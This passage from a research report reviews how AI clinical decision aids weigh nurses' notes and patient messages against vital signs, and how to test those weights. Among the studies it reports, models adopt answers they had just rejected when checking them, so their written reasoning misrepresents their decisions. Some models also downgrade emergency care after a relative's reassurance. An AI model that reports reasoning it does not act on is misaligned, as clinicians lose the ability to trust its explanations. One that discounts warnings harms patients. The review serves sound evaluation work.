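The tests so far used artificial data or constructed conflicts. MIMIC-DOS, a benchmark Liu and colleagues built from MIMIC-IV, uses records of real intensive-care patients whose bedside assessments looked reassuring while their blood pressure was low. In the hour before each prediction, the patient's pain score was 0, and staff had rated the patient between calm and lightly sedated. Mean arterial pressure, an average over the heartbeat, was below 65 mmHg for more than five minutes in total. The models had to predict whether organ failure, as measured by the SOFA score, would worsen within 12 hours.

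About 9% of the 25,090 eligible patient-hours preceded such a decline. The researchers selected 1,000 of the eligible patient-hours, half followed by a decline and half not. Each model received 22 inputs. The pain score and the sedation score counted as subjective. The other 20 inputs included blood pressure, laboratory values and SOFA itself.

The table shows how often each system predicted a decline in the two groups of patients. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers in each group, so guessing would get 50%.

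| System | Decline predicted, patients who declined | Decline predicted, other patients | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 19.8% | 16.6% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 38.0% | 40.0% | 49.0% |
| LLaDA2.1 | 93.9% | 93.1% | 50.4% |
| Majority vote of the three | 42.9% | 44.0% | 49.4% |
| Debate, all answering at once | 27.5% | 25.7% | 50.9% |
| Debate, answering in turn | 33.6% | 33.8% | 49.9% |
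| CARE with GPT-OSS | 52.2% | 43.0% | 54.6% |
| CARE with Qwen3.5 | 65.2% | 64.4% | 50.4% |
| CARE with LLaDA2.1 | 62.3% | 63.4% | 49.5% |

The three models could hardly distinguish the two groups. They differed mainly in how readily they predicted a decline. If calm bedside scores had misled them, all three should have missed most of the declines, but LLaDA predicted a decline for nearly everyone.

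Liu and colleagues also tested 200 cases in which the bedside scores and the blood pressure both gave cause for concern. Among the patients who later declined, GPT-OSS predicted the decline in 22% and LLaDA in 85%. The models were about as lopsided as when the two sources conflicted, so the conflict can't be the main reason for their poor results. The task itself is also hard. The best of three conventional models, which the researchers trained on 400 other cases without the two subjective scores, reached a balanced accuracy of only 60.7%.

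CARE, the researchers' own method, combines two language models with ordinary software. GPT-5 writes a scale of risk categories and guidance on when to move a patient between them, without seeing any patient's values. Local software places the patient on the scale and later updates the category, while a local language model requests more data and makes the final decision. With GPT-OSS as the local model, CARE was the only language-model system that was right more than half the time in both groups. But its balanced accuracy was 3 points higher than that of GPT-OSS alone, and with a sample of 1,000 cases, that difference could be due to chance. With the other two local models, CARE did no better than guessing.

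CARE's last step matters more for human reports because a program checks for objective evidence before the system escalates a case. It looks at blood pressure, signs of poor circulation, kidney function, drugs that raise blood pressure, and organ failure. In one of the paper's examples, only blood pressure supported escalation, so the program downgraded the decision. This check may prevent false alarms, but it doesn't count a nurse's worry as support. If the 2 a.m. patient's measurements were all normal, a check like this would block the alarm even if the language model had fully understood the note.

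### Correct warnings and normal measurements

On the fictional ward, the report is worrying and the measurements are normal. None of the three main tests uses real reports to examine that conflict. Zhang and colleagues made the sensor right in every item, so following the person always counts as an error. They note that a person's own account is the most valid source for pain, fatigue or mood, and that systematically discounting it would do harm. Yet their benchmark would give a perfect score to a model that ignored everything users said. Their proposed method for suppressing a claim's influence inside the model has the same bias toward the sensor.

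MIMIC-DOS has only reassuring assessments, so it can't show a model ignoring a true warning either. It contains no prose, and its two subjective scores hardly vary between patients because the researchers selected patients by those scores. A model could discard both scores and lose almost nothing. Whether all of the assessments were reassuring is also debatable, since some of the patients were drowsy, and the nurse on the ward was worried because the patient was unusually quiet.

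The risk series of Carletti and colleagues are the exception, because the text was right in half of the first conflicts. The Qwen3 models tended to follow the numbers anyway, which is the closest these tests come to showing a language model discounting a correct report. But the reports were summaries that a program had written from the same kind of readings. They contained none of the information that sensors can't record, and that information is the main reason to want a nurse's note.

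Forecasting research has begun to study conflicts in which text could add information. *Aligned, Conflicting, or Unspecified?* (2026) tested ten pretrained models with and without accompanying text. The text helped fewer of them when it conflicted with the past trend. A conflicting report can be the most valuable kind if it describes a change that the numbers don't show yet.

All three main tests used open models to make the decisions, and the largest had 122 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 are probably much better at reading numbers, which should make them less likely to follow a user just because they can't interpret the sensor data. It could also lead them to give a nurse's note less weight relative to the monitor's readings. No published test of these models has paired worrying notes with normal vital signs in patients whose outcomes are known.

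## How the wording of a report changes its influence

The nurse on the fictional ward might have typed "quietr than usual , didnt touch dinner" in a hurry. A more cautious nurse might have written that the patient "seems maybe a bit quieter". If a model gives either note less weight than a tidy, confident one, its risk estimate depends partly on who was on duty. Most research on this uses messages from patients, whose writing varies even more than nurses' does.

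### Typing errors, extra spaces and dramatic language

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed patients' messages in nine ways and compared four language models' advice on the original and changed versions. The messages were 61 questions from fictional cancer patients and 147 posts from a Reddit health forum. Five of the changes were mechanical: typing errors, extra spaces, all capitals, all lowercase, and exclamation marks instead of periods. A small language model made the other four, which were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the message sound more uncertain, and making it more colorful. "I've developed a rash" became "I think I've developed a rash" in the uncertain version and "Oh god, I've developed a rash" in the colorful one.

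Language models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so the researchers counted only differences beyond that baseline rate. They report that advice on whether to manage the problem at home changed in about 7 to 9% more cases on average. The table gives the increases in percentage points for four of the nine changes.

| Change to the message | Home-care advice changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Changed to "manage at home", wrongly |
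|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Across all nine changes, the shift toward managing at home averaged about 4 points. Advice on seeing a clinician or getting a test changed less. Uncertain language, typing errors and extra spaces did not significantly reduce recommendations for tests and referrals. Overall accuracy stayed the same, so some of the models' other answers must have improved while these got worse.

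With extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. After most of the edits, they were also more likely to wrongly advise women against seeing a clinician. Several of the edits changed home-care advice more often for men, but the models were still more likely to wrongly tell women to stay at home.

Some edits may have changed the content of messages as well as their form. In the paper's example of extra spaces, the word "male" appears twice in the middle of a woman's message about her rash. If the models received that text, the test also changed the patient's apparent gender, and the gap between women and men after this edit would be unreliable. A second run, with the models' randomness turned off, doesn't resolve this uncertainty. Its table lists a 24.0% rate of change for unaltered messages and 24.6% with extra spaces, which would mean the spaces had very little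 effect, but the accompanying text treats the rate for unaltered messages as zero.

Newer models have also long since overtaken the ones tested, which were GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med.

### Medical students and newer models

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave 800 texts to 36 medical students and to four models of the same generation. They concluded that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students. However, they measured consistency by mutual information, or how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the changed one. A model that recommends a test for every patient, whatever the wording, is perfectly consistent but scores zero on this measure. This puts the models at a disadvantage, because they recommended tests or other resources for nearly everyone.

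The students were more sensitive to format than the models were. They recommended managing at home over 30% more often when they read GPT-4's summary of a simulated consultation than when they read the original case, while the models' recommendations hardly changed on average. The summary may have left out facts the students needed, so they weren't necessarily reacting to its style. Either way, software that summarizes a nurse's note could weaken the note before a doctor reads it.

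Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested irrelevant content instead of untidy wording. They asked four models for the risk that a fictional psychiatric patient would need hospital care, then added up to 50 details such as eye color or a liking for chocolate. The abstract reports significant effects for all models and prompts, but the detailed results are weaker. GPT-4o mini's scores drifted further as details accumulated under all four prompts, Llama 3.3's under three and Claude Sonnet 4.6's under two, though one of the two Claude results missed the study's corrected threshold for significance. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no reliable drift under most prompts. The main measure doesn't distinguish between higher and lower risk scores, so a larger drift doesn't show that the models discounted the relevant facts.

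No one appears to have repeated the nine changes on current models. The closest test is *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026), in which five models from late 2025 and early 2026 judged how urgently patients in 17 scenarios needed care. The models were right 68.0% of the time with structured clinical descriptions, 66.1% with the same content in a patient's words, and 61.2% with a very brief message. These differences could be due to chance, and the brief messages also left out facts.

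Plain wording didn't always lead the models to choose less care. For a severe asthma attack, they chose emergency care in 10 of 25 trials with the structured description, 12 with the patient's wording and all 25 with the brief message. The structured description may have contained details that made the attack seem less urgent.

### What a hedge is worth

A model should sometimes respond to wording. "I think I've developed a rash" is weaker evidence of a rash than "I've developed a rash", because people tend to hedge when they are less sure. The uncertain messages therefore differed from the originals in content as well as form, so some of the changed advice may have been reasonable. Extra spaces carry almost no information, since they usually come from a typing slip or a software fault. Typing errors fall in between, because they mean little from a busy nurse but can be a sign of stroke in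 a patient who suddenly can't type properly.

An experiment can separate the effect of a note's wording from the effect of its spacing by varying the two independently. In a made-up example, past records show that 24% of patients got worse after a nurse wrote "he is confused", and 10% after "he may be confused". Researchers add extra spaces to copies of both kinds of note, then ask two models to estimate the patient's risk of getting worse from each original and each copy.

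| Note | Patients who got worse | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is confused", tidy | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| "Is confused", extra spaces | 24% | 15% | 24% |
| "May be confused", tidy | 10% | 10% | 24% |
| "May be confused", extra spaces | 10% | 6% | 24% |

Model A handles hedges correctly but discounts untidy notes. Model B gives the same answer however the note is worded, so it would pass a test that counts any change in the answer as a fault, even though it greatly overestimates the risk after a hedged note.

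The researchers need to add the spaces themselves, because untidiness in real records may carry some information. Nurses may write untidy notes mostly on busy nights or about patients who need urgent help. The value of a hedge, however, has to come from real records, because only they show how often hedged remarks turned out to be true. That value is an average, so a model that applies it will give too little weight to remarks from people who hedge out of politeness about things they are certain of.

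The studies above show that hedges and dramatic language change advice. They don't show how much of that change is a mistake, because none of them compared hedged messages with what later happened to the patients.

### When relatives say it is nothing

A human report may sometimes have too much influence. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool within days of its launch. They wrote 60 case descriptions and presented each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble accessing care, and whether family or friends had downplayed the symptoms. The tool chose among four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency room.

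Half of the descriptions were borderline, meaning that physicians considered two neighboring levels acceptable. In these, the tool's advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses with the reassurance and 8 of 240 without it. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) describes this as a marked shift toward less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. That ratio compares versions of the same case, so it differs from the overall fourfold increase in how often the advice shifted. The shifts did little harm by the study's own standard, since only about three of the 480 borderline responses recommended less care than the physicians considered acceptable.

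Reassurance had no significant effect in clear cases that needed prompt care. The tool recommended too little care in 13.4% of responses with reassurance and 17.9% without it. In their reply to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model's recommendation is easier to change in borderline cases because the model is already uncertain about them. A model that weighed the evidence correctly would behave similarly, since even weak evidence can change a close decision. The study didn't measure the likelihood ratio of the reassurance, so it is unclear whether the tool gave it too much weight.

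Other models reacted differently to the same prompts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested them on the versions of two emergencies that described only symptoms. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, whether or not a relative offered reassurance. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for a dangerous complication of diabetes in all eight versions without reassurance, but in only one of the eight with it. For the asthma attack, the count was five of eight without reassurance and two of eight with it. These numbers are small, but a relative's opinion should hardly matter in a diabetic emergency, so Claude seems to have given it too much weight.

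The required answer format can also distort such results. In a test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, three models recommended emergency care for the asthma attack in all 25 trials when they could answer freely, but in at most six when they had to pick one of four letters. However, removing the format from the original study's prompts helped some models and hurt others. According to Pulse Today, OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool.

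### Doubt already written into the note

Much of what a model learns about a patient's experience comes second-hand, from a clinician's notes on what the patient said. The clinician's choice of verb can indicate whether they believed the patient. Writing "she claims the pain is worse" instead of "she says the pain is worse" can lead a later reader, who never heard the patient, to discount the report.

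Beach and colleagues (2021), in *Testimonial Injustice*, measured how common such language was in one American internal medicine clinic. They read 600 notes and identified three signs of disbelief: quotation marks around a patient's words (had a "reaction" to the medication); judgment words such as "claims" and "insists"; and evidentials, which present a symptom as hearsay. They then used software to search for these signs in 9,251 other notes by 165 physicians about 3,374 patients. The odds that a note contained at least one quotation were 48% higher for Black patients than for white patients, and the odds of a judgment word were 25% higher. Notes about Black patients also contained more evidentials. Notes about women had 22% higher odds of containing a quotation than notes about men, but did not differ in judgment words or evidentials.

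These signs are imperfect. According to *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, doctors have written that patients "deny" or "complain of" symptoms for nearly 200 years. They may mean nothing by it, so a model that treated "denies chest pain" as a sign of doubt would misinterpret a routine phrase. For this reason, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, dropped quotations and evidentials and searched only for more explicit terms, including "claims", "insists" and "poor historian" (someone who gives an unreliable account of their illness). Only 0.82% of 13 million notes from one health system contained such a term, but the odds were 29% higher for Black patients than for white patients after adjustment for factors such as age, insurance, substance use and severe mental illness.

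Neither study checked whether the doubted patients' accounts were accurate. "Poor historian" may be a fair description of someone with dementia, and a model should rely less on that person's account. But if clinicians doubt Black patients more often without good reason, a model that treats every "claims" as a reason for doubt will repeat their mistake.

Current models make different treatment decisions depending on how a note describes the patient. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions (sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia). They then replaced up to 21 phrases with wording that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient, leaving vital signs and laboratory results unchanged. With the altered notes, all nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to choose less intensive care. Altering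 a single sentence changed decisions significantly, and doubt affected treatment more than blame or disparagement. The patient's race, gender and age affected decisions far less than the wording did.

The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, which has no laboratory test, so a model that discounts the patient's account has little other evidence to use.

Some of the altered phrases also changed the facts. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient couldn't refill a prescription because he had moved and had difficulty getting to an appointment. In the other version, he "no-showed" and was "poorly compliant". In the cirrhosis note, "has remained abstinent from alcohol" became "claims to have remained abstinent", which could matter for a transplant referral if the doctor had grounds for doubt. The scores also measured how much care a model chose, and the most intensive option isn't always the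 best.

Letting the models reason at length before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Asking them to first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well, apparently because they often failed to recognize the biased phrases. Better rewriting could also remove justified doubts, for example by changing every "claims" to "says".

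## How to test whether a report gets the right weight

Developers usually test whether a decision aid uses a nurse's note by ablation, comparing the aid's predictions with and without the note. This shows whether the aid's accuracy depends on the note, but not whether the note has the right weight, because too much weight can reduce accuracy as much as too little.

In the earlier worked example, the outcome was the sum of what the monitor measures and what the nurse notices, each with a variance of 1, and the correct weight for both was 1. A model that weights the monitor correctly but ignores the note has an average squared error of 1. Giving the note a weight of either 0.5 or 1.5 reduces the error to 0.25. An ablation would therefore show the same benefit from the note in both cases, even though one model gives it too little weight and the other too much.

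### What ablation, attention and average accuracy miss

Ablation is also misleading when inputs overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes a source's value alone from its marginal value, which is what it adds to the information already present. The marginal value can be smaller or larger than the value alone. If a note mostly repeats the monitor data, removing either one may change very little, even though the model would fail if both were removed.

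Tests with missing sensors have a similar limit. In *MuteBench*, Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained and tested six fusion models on nine physiological datasets with some of the inputs missing. On one set of heart tracings, a model's AUROC fell by only 0.014 when half the leads were missing, while a different model's fell by 0.075 on another set. These results are useful to a hospital whose sensors often fail, but a small loss can mean either that the model compensated well for the missing leads or that it had hardly used them.

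Some developers instead examine the model's internal signals. Earlier results on text and images showed that attention is a poor guide to influence, and other internal signals can also mislead. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models answers proposed by an outside source. On logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted that answer 93% to 100% of the time. The researchers could read a Llama model's verdict from its internal state, but changing that signal barely affected the model's decision, whereas the corresponding change in a Gemma model did affect its decision. So a model may register that a note is alarming, and even write that it is, without using the note in its decision.

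Average accuracy is also a weak test because the sources seldom disagree. On the fictional ward, 88 of 1,000 patients have normal vital signs and a note of concern, and 12 of them get worse. An aid that ignores the note misses those 12, while one that raises an alarm for all 88 is wrong about 76. Ignoring the note makes the share of correct predictions 6.4 percentage points higher, though a hospital may well prefer 76 unnecessary visits to 12 missed patients.

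AUROC isn't enough to test whether a report gets the right weight, because it can rise even when more individual estimates get worse than improve. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, had a language model estimate intensive-care patients' risk at several points in time, with and without its own previous estimate in the prompt. When the model predicted who would need drugs to maintain their blood pressure, including the previous estimate raised the AUROC from 0.574 to 0.582 but made 46.7% of the individual estimates less accurate and only 28.8% more accurate.

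### The two-weight model

Barua and colleagues developed a method that measures the weights directly, for models that receive an image and a text passage. Each question has two candidate answers, one supported by the passage and one by the image. For example, a passage describes an overcast, gray sky while the photograph shows a clear blue one. The method treats the model's preference between "gray" and "blue" as a sum:

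log-odds with both sources = prior + text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence

The researchers asked the model each question four times, with neither source, with each source alone, and with both. The prior is the model's log-odds with neither source, and each source's evidence strength is how much the log-odds change when the model is given that source alone. Only the two integration weights remain unknown, and the researchers estimated them from many questions at once.

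They tested four open models on 2,765 questions about scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes. To vary the strength of the evidence, they blurred the images and replaced words in the passages with random ones. Each kind of damage had six levels, including no damage, which gave 36 combinations. They fitted the weights on the 11 combinations in which at most one source was damaged, then used those weights to predict the models' preferences on new questions in the other 25.

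R-squared measures how much these predictions explain of the variation in preferences, and a value of 1 means they explain all of it. The ranges below cover the three kinds of question.

| Model | R-squared | Text evidence ÷ image evidence | Text weight ÷ image weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.85 | 1.4 to 2.7 | 1.06 to 1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.80 | 1.4 to 2.9 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.69 | 1.4 to 3.8 | 0.96 to 1.27 |
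| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.86 | 1.9 to 3.1 | 0.56 to 0.65 |

Simpler explanations predicted the preferences less well. Assuming that the models just followed whichever source was more convincing on its own lowered R-squared by 0.22 to 0.35. Setting both weights to 1 lowered it by 0.14 to 0.32. Letting the weight of one source depend on the strength of the other raised R-squared by at most 0.001.

The original weights also fit nearly as well as new ones when the researchers changed the kind of damage by blacking out parts of the images and making the passages gradually vaguer. Fitting new weights raised R-squared by at most 0.021 and changed the ratio of text weight to image weight by less than 10% in every case. If the weights changed with every kind of damage, they would reveal little about the model.

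### How a model can follow text and weigh images more

Qwen3.5-4B gives images more weight than text on all three kinds of question, yet it leans toward the text on real-world scenes. With undamaged inputs, the passage alone moves the model's log-odds by an average of 4.77 toward the text answer, and the image alone moves them by an average of 1.65 toward the image answer. With weights of 0.48 for text and 0.71 for images, the passage contributes 2.27 and the image 1.17.

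On scanned documents, the same model's evidence from the image is much stronger, and the contributions are nearly equal, at 2.36 for the passage and 2.48 for the image. A study that counted only which source the model followed might conclude that the model's bias had changed, when the weights were similar and the evidence was different.

The ratio of the weights doesn't show whether a human report counts for less when it is combined with other evidence. In the main fits, both weights were below 1 for every model, so each source counted for less together with the other than alone. Part of this may be an artifact, since random error in measured evidence strength tends to pull fitted weights toward zero. When the researchers fitted averages over many questions, the weights rose, and some exceeded 1. A few of the smaller biases also changed direction. For example, Gemma's ratio on real-world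 scenes fell from 1.27 to 0.95. Qwen3.5 and GLM favored images under both methods.

All four models are small, but the two-weight model fit three larger ones, of up to 12 billion parameters, about as well. A more important limit is that neither answer counted as correct, so the method measures the weights a model uses, not the ones it should use.

### Probing the ward's decision aid

The same approach works for a note and vital signs. The table uses the fictional aid that gives the note an integration weight of 0.3. A tester gives the aid every combination of inputs and converts each risk it returns into log-odds.

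| Vital signs | Note of concern | Estimated risk | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Not provided | 5.0% | −2.94 |
| Not provided | Provided | 24.0% | −1.15 |
| Normal | Not provided | 2.6% | −3.64 |
| Normal | Provided | 4.3% | −3.10 |
| Abnormal | Not provided | 13.6% | −1.85 |
| Abnormal | Provided | 21.3% | −1.31 |

The note raises the log-odds by 1.79 when it is the only input, but by only 0.54 when vital signs are included, whether they are normal or abnormal. Changing the vital signs from normal to abnormal raises the log-odds by 1.79 with or without the note, so the vital signs keep their full weight. The note's weight is 0.54 divided by 1.79, or about 0.3.

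The tester needs more than one patient to work out the two weights. With only the patient whose vital signs are normal, weights of 0.3 for the note and 1 for the vital signs fit the results, but so do weights of about 0.1 and 0.5. Adding the patient with abnormal signs lets the tester tell which pair is right. A real test would use hundreds of patients, because the estimates would vary and the two-weight model would only fit approximately.

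When withholding the notes, the tester should state in the prompt that they are unavailable, because a model may treat an empty note field as evidence that there was nothing to report. A fusion model can't take such an instruction, and if its training data included no patients without vital signs, its estimate from the note alone may be meaningless.

The form of the answer also matters, so a hospital should run the test on whatever number triggers its alarm. Barua and colleagues calculated their log-odds from the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of each answer. The log-odds agreed with the answer the model chose after reasoning in 75% to 82% of the cases where that choice was consistent. But they aren't estimates of medical risk. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* makes this distinction in its subtitle, "next-word probability is not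 pre-test probability".

### Comparing evidence strength with outcomes

The two-weight model takes the aid's response to the note alone as given, but that response may be wrong. Testers can check it against the note's likelihood ratio in past patients' records. On the fictional ward the ratio is 6, so a note should raise the log-odds by ln 6, or 1.79.

| Evidence strength of the note | Integration weight | Rise next to vital signs | Diagnosis |
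|---|---|---|---|
| 1.79 | 1 | 1.79 | Correct |
| 1.79 | 0.3 | 0.54 | Values the note correctly, then underuses it |
| 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 | Undervalues the note from the start |
| 3.58 | 0.5 | 1.79 | Two errors cancel out |

An aid that raises the log-odds by 0.54 will miss the ward patient whether its evidence strength or its integration weight is too low, but the two faults need different remedies. If the evidence strength is too low, the tester should also ask the aid to list the facts in the note. If the list is wrong, the aid misread the note. Otherwise, it understood the words but not how often such patients get worse.

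*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* is a precedent that uses medical tests instead of notes. A language model and 553 clinicians estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. In the pneumonia case, the reference range was 25% to 42% before the test and 46% to 65% after a positive result, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. The model's median estimates were 72% and 95%, which imply a ratio of 7.4. For a negative result, the reference ratio was about 0.33 and the model's was 0.13, so the model changed its estimates too much after both results.

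The clinicians' median estimates correspond to ratios of 4.8 and 0.25, closer to the reference than the model's in both directions. Yet after a negative result, the model's estimate of 25% was much more accurate than the clinicians' 50%, because its overreaction partly made up for starting too high. These ratios are rough because they come from medians for one case, but they show why an accurate final estimate doesn't prove that a model gave the evidence the right weight.

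Estimating likelihood ratios for notes takes a lot of data. With the ward's 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval around the ratio of 6 runs from about 4.5 to 8.1. Among only the patients with normal vital signs, it runs from 4.0 to 9.1. A hospital with these records couldn't show that an aid using a ratio of 5 was wrong.

The note's ratio among patients with the same vital signs is also the right standard for judging the note's effect when it is combined with those signs. In the earlier example, where nurses partly react to the monitor and the ratio falls from 6 to 4, the ideal integration weight is 0.77 instead of 1. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) tests language models on artificial evidence with four levels of dependence, for which the correct probability is known exactly. It separately measures whether a model follows an instruction to count shared evidence once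 and whether following it brings the model's answer closer to the correct probability. A model that always discounts a second source could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

### Testing whether weights shift when a source gets worse

A good aid should also change its weights when a source becomes less reliable. BayesBench, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, tests this with four estimation tasks. A model has to locate a marker on a line, compare the lengths of two lines, estimate the straight-line distance between the ends of a maze path, and use a transcript to estimate how long a conversation lasted. The first three tasks come as text, an image or both.

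The benchmark scores accuracy, how efficiently a model combines text and image, and whether its behavior changes in the right direction. To test the last of these, the researchers blur the images, tell the model that its data is noisy, give it the range of recent values or show it more of the earlier trials. Each change should make the model rely more on what it already expects and less on the current measurement. A model gains a point if it shifts this way or stays the same, and loses a point if it shifts the other way. It gets no points if it nearly ignores the measurement. With five changes to each of three tasks, scores range from −15 to 15.

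GPT-5 Mini had the highest score, 11.9, even though it used images inefficiently. On the maze task, its error was 0.01 with text alone and 0.2 with the image alone, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average. If these errors are independent and average out to zero, inverse-variance weighting gives the image a weight of only 0.25%. But the image affected GPT-5 Mini's answers when it had both. Even a weight of 10% would roughly double its error, to 0.022.

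The two results are compatible because the consistency score counts only the direction of a change, not its size. The blur tests use the model's answers to images alone, so they show whether it relies more on its expectations, but not whether it relies more on the text. The researchers examined that separately and found that many models gave the image less weight when it was blurred, at least when comparing line lengths.

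GPT-5 Mini had another advantage on the maze because the researchers could only reduce its step-by-step reasoning, whereas they could turn it off in the other models, and the text described the path in enough detail to calculate the answer. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but the distinction between the direction and size of a change in weight still applies. A ward aid that raises the note's weight from 0.30 to 0.31 when the last vital signs are six hours old will still fail to flag the patient, because the change is in the right direction but too small.

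### Conflicts in both directions

A fair test needs worrying notes paired with normal measurements and reassuring notes paired with abnormal ones. Each source should be right in half of these conflicts, so that a model that always follows one source scores 50%. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the sensor was always right.

So does every other model, unless something indicates which source to believe. The tester can provide that by giving each source a reliability of 60%, 75% or 90%. If both outcomes are equally likely and the sources make independent errors, the note should be right in the following share of conflicts:

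| Reliability of the note | Measurements 60% reliable | Measurements 75% reliable | Measurements 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 33% | 14% |
| 75% | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 86% | 75% | 50% |

If all nine cells have the same number of cases, each source is right half the time overall, and a model that always follows the more reliable source is right 67% of the time. The model's probabilities are more revealing than its choices. For example, if the note's chance of being right is 86% in the table but the model puts it at 55%, the model correctly follows the note but still discounts it.

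Language models can be insensitive to a source's stated reliability. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added hints to four-choice questions, such as that a professor, a friend or a dog thought the answer was C. They ran each prompt hundreds of times and calculated log-odds from how often the model chose the hinted answer, a method that also works when a model's internal probabilities aren't available. If a source has accuracy r and spreads its errors evenly over the other three options, its hint has a likelihood ratio of 3r/(1 − r). That ratio is 7 for a source that is right 70% of the time and 1 for a source at chance, which is 25%.

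Two small models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, moved substantially toward the hinted answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25%. They did the same at 0%, where the hint should have counted against that answer. When the hint was that the answer was not C, they moved away from C, so they could use explicit negative information. Larger models may do better, but a test with only reliable sources would not have revealed the problem.

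A tester should both tell the model how reliable a source is and show it the source's earlier reports alongside what turned out to be true. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) uses fictional informants with such records, so a model can't rely on what it has learned about real people or newspapers. It also cites the Learn2Discern benchmark, which distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but failing to use that judgment. A tester could tell the two apart by asking the model to estimate the nurse's reliability in a separate prompt.

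Telling a model a rate can affect it very differently from showing it past results. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) measures how easily new results override what a model has learned about a rate. In one test, when Qwen3.8-27B generated further results, a record of 64 past results carried as much weight as 21 observations should, while a stated rate carried the weight of only 2.6. The record's weight rose to 111 when the new results continued on the same line, so a line break can evidently matter more than the amount of evidence.

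The test should repeat every case with the sources in the opposite order, with both sources in words, and with both in numbers. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the findings of 1,050 published cases one at a time, and the models could wait or commit to a diagnosis at any point. Reordering the early findings changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these changes probably came from models committing too soon, since reordering also changed which findings they had seen when they answered. A test of the weights alone should present all the evidence before asking for an answer.

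### Real patients and altered records

Artificial cases can test whether a model follows stated reliabilities, but only data from real patients can show how much evidence a note like "quieter than usual" provides. Zeng and Zhang's study is a useful template, although it used measurements, not nursing notes. They took 2,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, half of whom later needed a ventilator, and used only records from before that point. They altered the respiratory measurements to look better or worse by matched amounts, at three strengths, and added controls in which the new information was neutral or redundant.

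The main model, Qwen3-8B, moved its risk estimate in the right direction in most cases and barely changed it in response to the controls. But strong signs of worsening raised the estimate by 45 percentage points on average, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by 26. Estimates had more room to rise than to fall, which explains only part of the gap. A test that used only worrying notes could therefore miss that a model gives too little weight to reassuring ones.

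Changing the previous risk estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90%, while keeping the measurements the same, raised the new estimate by 26 points. A ward aid that receives its own earlier score may react slowly to the 2 a.m. note because of that score alone, so the tester should run each case with and without the score.

Altered records can't show whether an aid changes its estimate by the right amount, because nobody knows what would have happened to the altered patient. Testing this requires unaltered records in which the human report and the sensor data conflict. On the fictional ward, 12 patients per 1,000 have normal vital signs and a note of concern and then get worse, so a tester would need about 8,300 patients to find 100 such cases. If the tester then balances the sample so that half of the patients with normal vital signs and a note of concern got worse, the correct average risk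 for these patients becomes 50% instead of 13.6%, and the aid's estimates need the same adjustment before any comparison. The outcome label also has to include the kinds of deterioration that nurses notice and account for treatment prompted by the notes.

Clinicians could also grade the aid's written reasoning. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has a five-point scale for how well a model revises its diagnosis. Models get lower marks for overreacting to findings, underweighting them, or counting related ones twice. Graders skip the scale when a case presents everything at once, since there is no revision to observe. Good marks wouldn't prove that the reasoning determined the answer, because the models in Kawada and Kellis's tests often adopted answers they had rejected.

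### Testing for unused human expertise

All of these tests require researchers to give the aid different inputs. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that needs only past records. It checks whether people's judgments predict outcomes among patients whose model inputs are identical. If they do, the people have information that no model could extract from those inputs.

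The test, called ExpertTest, starts by pairing patients with the same input values. Suppose the doctor admitted one patient in a pair, who then needed emergency treatment, and sent the other home, who was fine. Swapping the decisions would produce two mistakes. If the doctor had no information beyond these inputs, pairs in which a swap removes two mistakes would be equally common. ExpertTest randomly swaps decisions within pairs, counts the mistakes and repeats this many times. The p-value is approximately the share of these shuffled datasets in which the decisions make no more mistakes than the real ones.

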